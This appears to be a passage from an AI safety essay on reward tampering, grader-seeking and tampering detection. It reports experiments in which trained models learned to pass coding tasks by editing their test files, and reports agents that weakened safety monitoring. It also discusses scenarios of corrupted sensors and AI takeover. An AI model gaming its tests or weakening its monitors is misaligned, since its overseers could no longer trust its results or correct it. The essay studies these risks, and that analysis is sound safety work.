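The researchers also tested morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They compared the grader's influence on these choices with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and some invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the others. The other three's influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, the gaps among those three should have grown too.

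This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a low score on another model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

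This tendency was stronger in a model that had learned to tamper with its tests. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the files that tested it. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much their documents changed its choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list. On average, the grader's supposed preference shifted that choice by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Rewarding tampering may therefore teach a model to seek its grader's approval more generally, in which case preventing such rewards would have benefits beyond the tests.

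The experiment also suggests a possible limit to those benefits. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A system like this might keep accurate burglary records if it believed auditors were checking them, but it would have much less reason to prevent assaults it believed nobody was counting.

### How much of the danger detection would remove

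Some evidence supports the hope that solving tampering would remove much of the danger. Roger and colleagues considered tampering the part of ELK with the best combination of importance and tractability. Several of the abuses in Christiano's account of policing, such as hidden failures and suppressed complaints, involve corrupted evidence. If most proxy failure took this form, a reliable detector could prevent much of the damage.

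The remaining danger would also seem smaller to anyone who doubts the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. According to a commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Greenblatt and Roger consider that scenario a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The detectors are the weak point in this optimistic view, because their best scores come mainly from tampering that researchers planted or could label, and none has protected an institution from a system that was trying to evade it.

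A more modest claim is that detection gives people more time and improves oversight. In Christiano's account, people cope for a while by recognising failures and improving their measures, which is much harder when the measures are false. With accurate figures for both burglaries and assaults, the city's residents could see what the new patrols had done and demand a different target. Experiments with coding agents provide some support for this claim. Locking the scoring program stopped one kind of tampering, and penalties based on a detector greatly reduced cheating.

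The value of that time depends on what people do with it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expected one of these two extremes and thought the stages in between were unstable. Christiano agreed that events could move quickly and guessed that an AI takeover might follow about a year after things went wrong.

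The same exchange contains the best argument that tampering detection does not address the central problem. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about AI systems that reprogram cameras. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still prevent the most obvious failures, including corrupted sensors, for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve stages that hint at what is happening, and a weaker AI system could recognise these hints. He therefore expected the videos to "still look fine" when society had already gone wrong, and people would need to understand facts beyond their comprehension to see the problem.

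If he was right, a tampering detector would mostly solve a problem that people would have solved anyway. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that the loss of influence they describe can happen without corrupt measurements. Both arguments are forecasts, and Højmark and colleagues' results support only one part of them, that training tends to make a model follow its grader.

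Events since 2019 have partly supported Christiano's expectation about sensors. By 2026, coding agents were rewriting the programs that scored them, and OpenAI had reported agents that weakened its safety monitoring. So developers had not yet prevented even fairly obvious corruption. People did notice these cases, as he predicted, though nobody knows how many others they missed.

On this evidence, the claim that detection gains time and improves oversight seems the easiest to defend. A detector could help only where figures are false, so the case for a larger benefit depends on how often institutions fail for that reason rather than because accurate figures leave out something important. Researchers could begin to estimate this from past failures of police forces, hospitals and schools, by checking whether the official figures were wrong or whether officials had met a badly chosen target.
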